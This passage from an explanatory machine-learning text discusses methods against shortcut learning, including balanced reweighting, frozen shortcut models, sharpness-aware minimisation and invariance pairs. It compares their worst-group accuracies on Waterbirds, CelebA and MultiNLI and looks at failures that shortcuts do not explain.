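Balanced reweighting also makes the two groups contribute equally, so in the first step the two interventions move the weights in the same direction. The push towards shape is weaker here, 0.18 instead of 0.5. Gradient starvation therefore still slows learning of the core feature, but it does less harm because the final predictions exclude the network that uses the shortcut.

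The frozen network must not be overconfident. If its margin were 5 instead of 2.2, the conflicting examples would dominate training, and the second network would start to learn the colour rule in reverse. Bayat and colleagues therefore calibrate the frozen outputs against the true labels, and take each example's output from a network that has not trained on it. A network that had trained on a conflicting example could have memorised it, and its correct answer would hide the shortcut's failure there.

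They compare the results with those of other methods. Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network finds hard, and Just Train Twice to examples that a first round of training got wrong. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% |
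| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Logit correction (trained beside a shortcut model) | 90.5% | 88.1% | – |
| Bayat and colleagues' method | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% |
| Group DRO (with group labels in training) | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% |

All the methods use group labels to choose their settings, and several figures come from the original papers, so small differences mean little. Overall, removing the reward for using the shortcut works at least as well as giving more weight to examples where the shortcut fails. This supports the view that the remaining error determines what a network learns next. But most of these networks were pretrained, and the figures don't show whether the gain came from better features or a better last layer.

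### Sharpness-aware minimisation

At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that this suppresses features the network has already learned well, giving the network more opportunity to learn the others.

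A balancing effect does not follow from the error terms alone. In the two-weight model, the ordinary second step is about (0.05, 0.17). If the gradient is instead taken at a point 0.5 away in the direction of rising loss, the step becomes (0.21, 0.26), which favours the shortcut more than the ordinary step does. This happens because moving the weights raises the majority's errors, which had nearly vanished, far more than the minority's. Any balancing effect must therefore depend on something this model lacks, such as hidden layers. Better worst-group accuracy would not be enough to establish such an effect, because the method also steers training towards flatter regions of the loss.

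### Failures that competition does not explain

If a shortcut is right in every training example, like the arrows in the chess book, competition can explain why the network learns it first, but the data contain no evidence that using it is a mistake. The interventions above also stop working. There are no conflicting examples to emphasise, and a frozen shortcut model could fit every example, leaving no error for the second network to correct.

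The original labels cannot show the network what to ignore, so this information has to come from somewhere else. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) supplies it as pairs of inputs that differ only in the shortcut, such as the same digit in two colours. The pairs often number less than 3% of the training set. Before each ordinary training step, an extra step makes the network treat the two inputs in a pair more alike. If its predictions still differ on too many pairs, the method shrinks the ordinary gradient so that the correction outweighs it.

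Competition also cannot explain errors on inputs that lack the core feature. If a scan is too coarse to show a collapsed lung, changing the gradients will not help a network find it. Izmailov and colleagues studied chest X-rays in which the shortcut was a chest drain, a treatment for collapsed lungs. Retraining the last layer often helped little, and they suggest that the network was already weighting its features well. If so, its remaining errors would have another cause, such as features that are missing from the images or that the network did not learn.

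Other shifts involve no shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced an ImageNet classifier's reliance on backgrounds, but this helped only slightly on a test set of drawings, paintings and other renditions, which differ from the training images mainly in style. Uselis and Oh found that classifiers trained on earlier layers improved average accuracy by 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and similar damage. A gain from using earlier layers is therefore not evidence that a shortcut caused the original errors.

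Even on Waterbirds, some of the failure may not come from the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network only on birds against plain grey, so the background could not predict the bird during that training. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% with grey backgrounds but 75.2% with ordinary ones, close to the 73.8% of the network trained with the shortcut. The network may have learned some association between birds and backgrounds from ImageNet, or it may not have learned to handle cluttered images.
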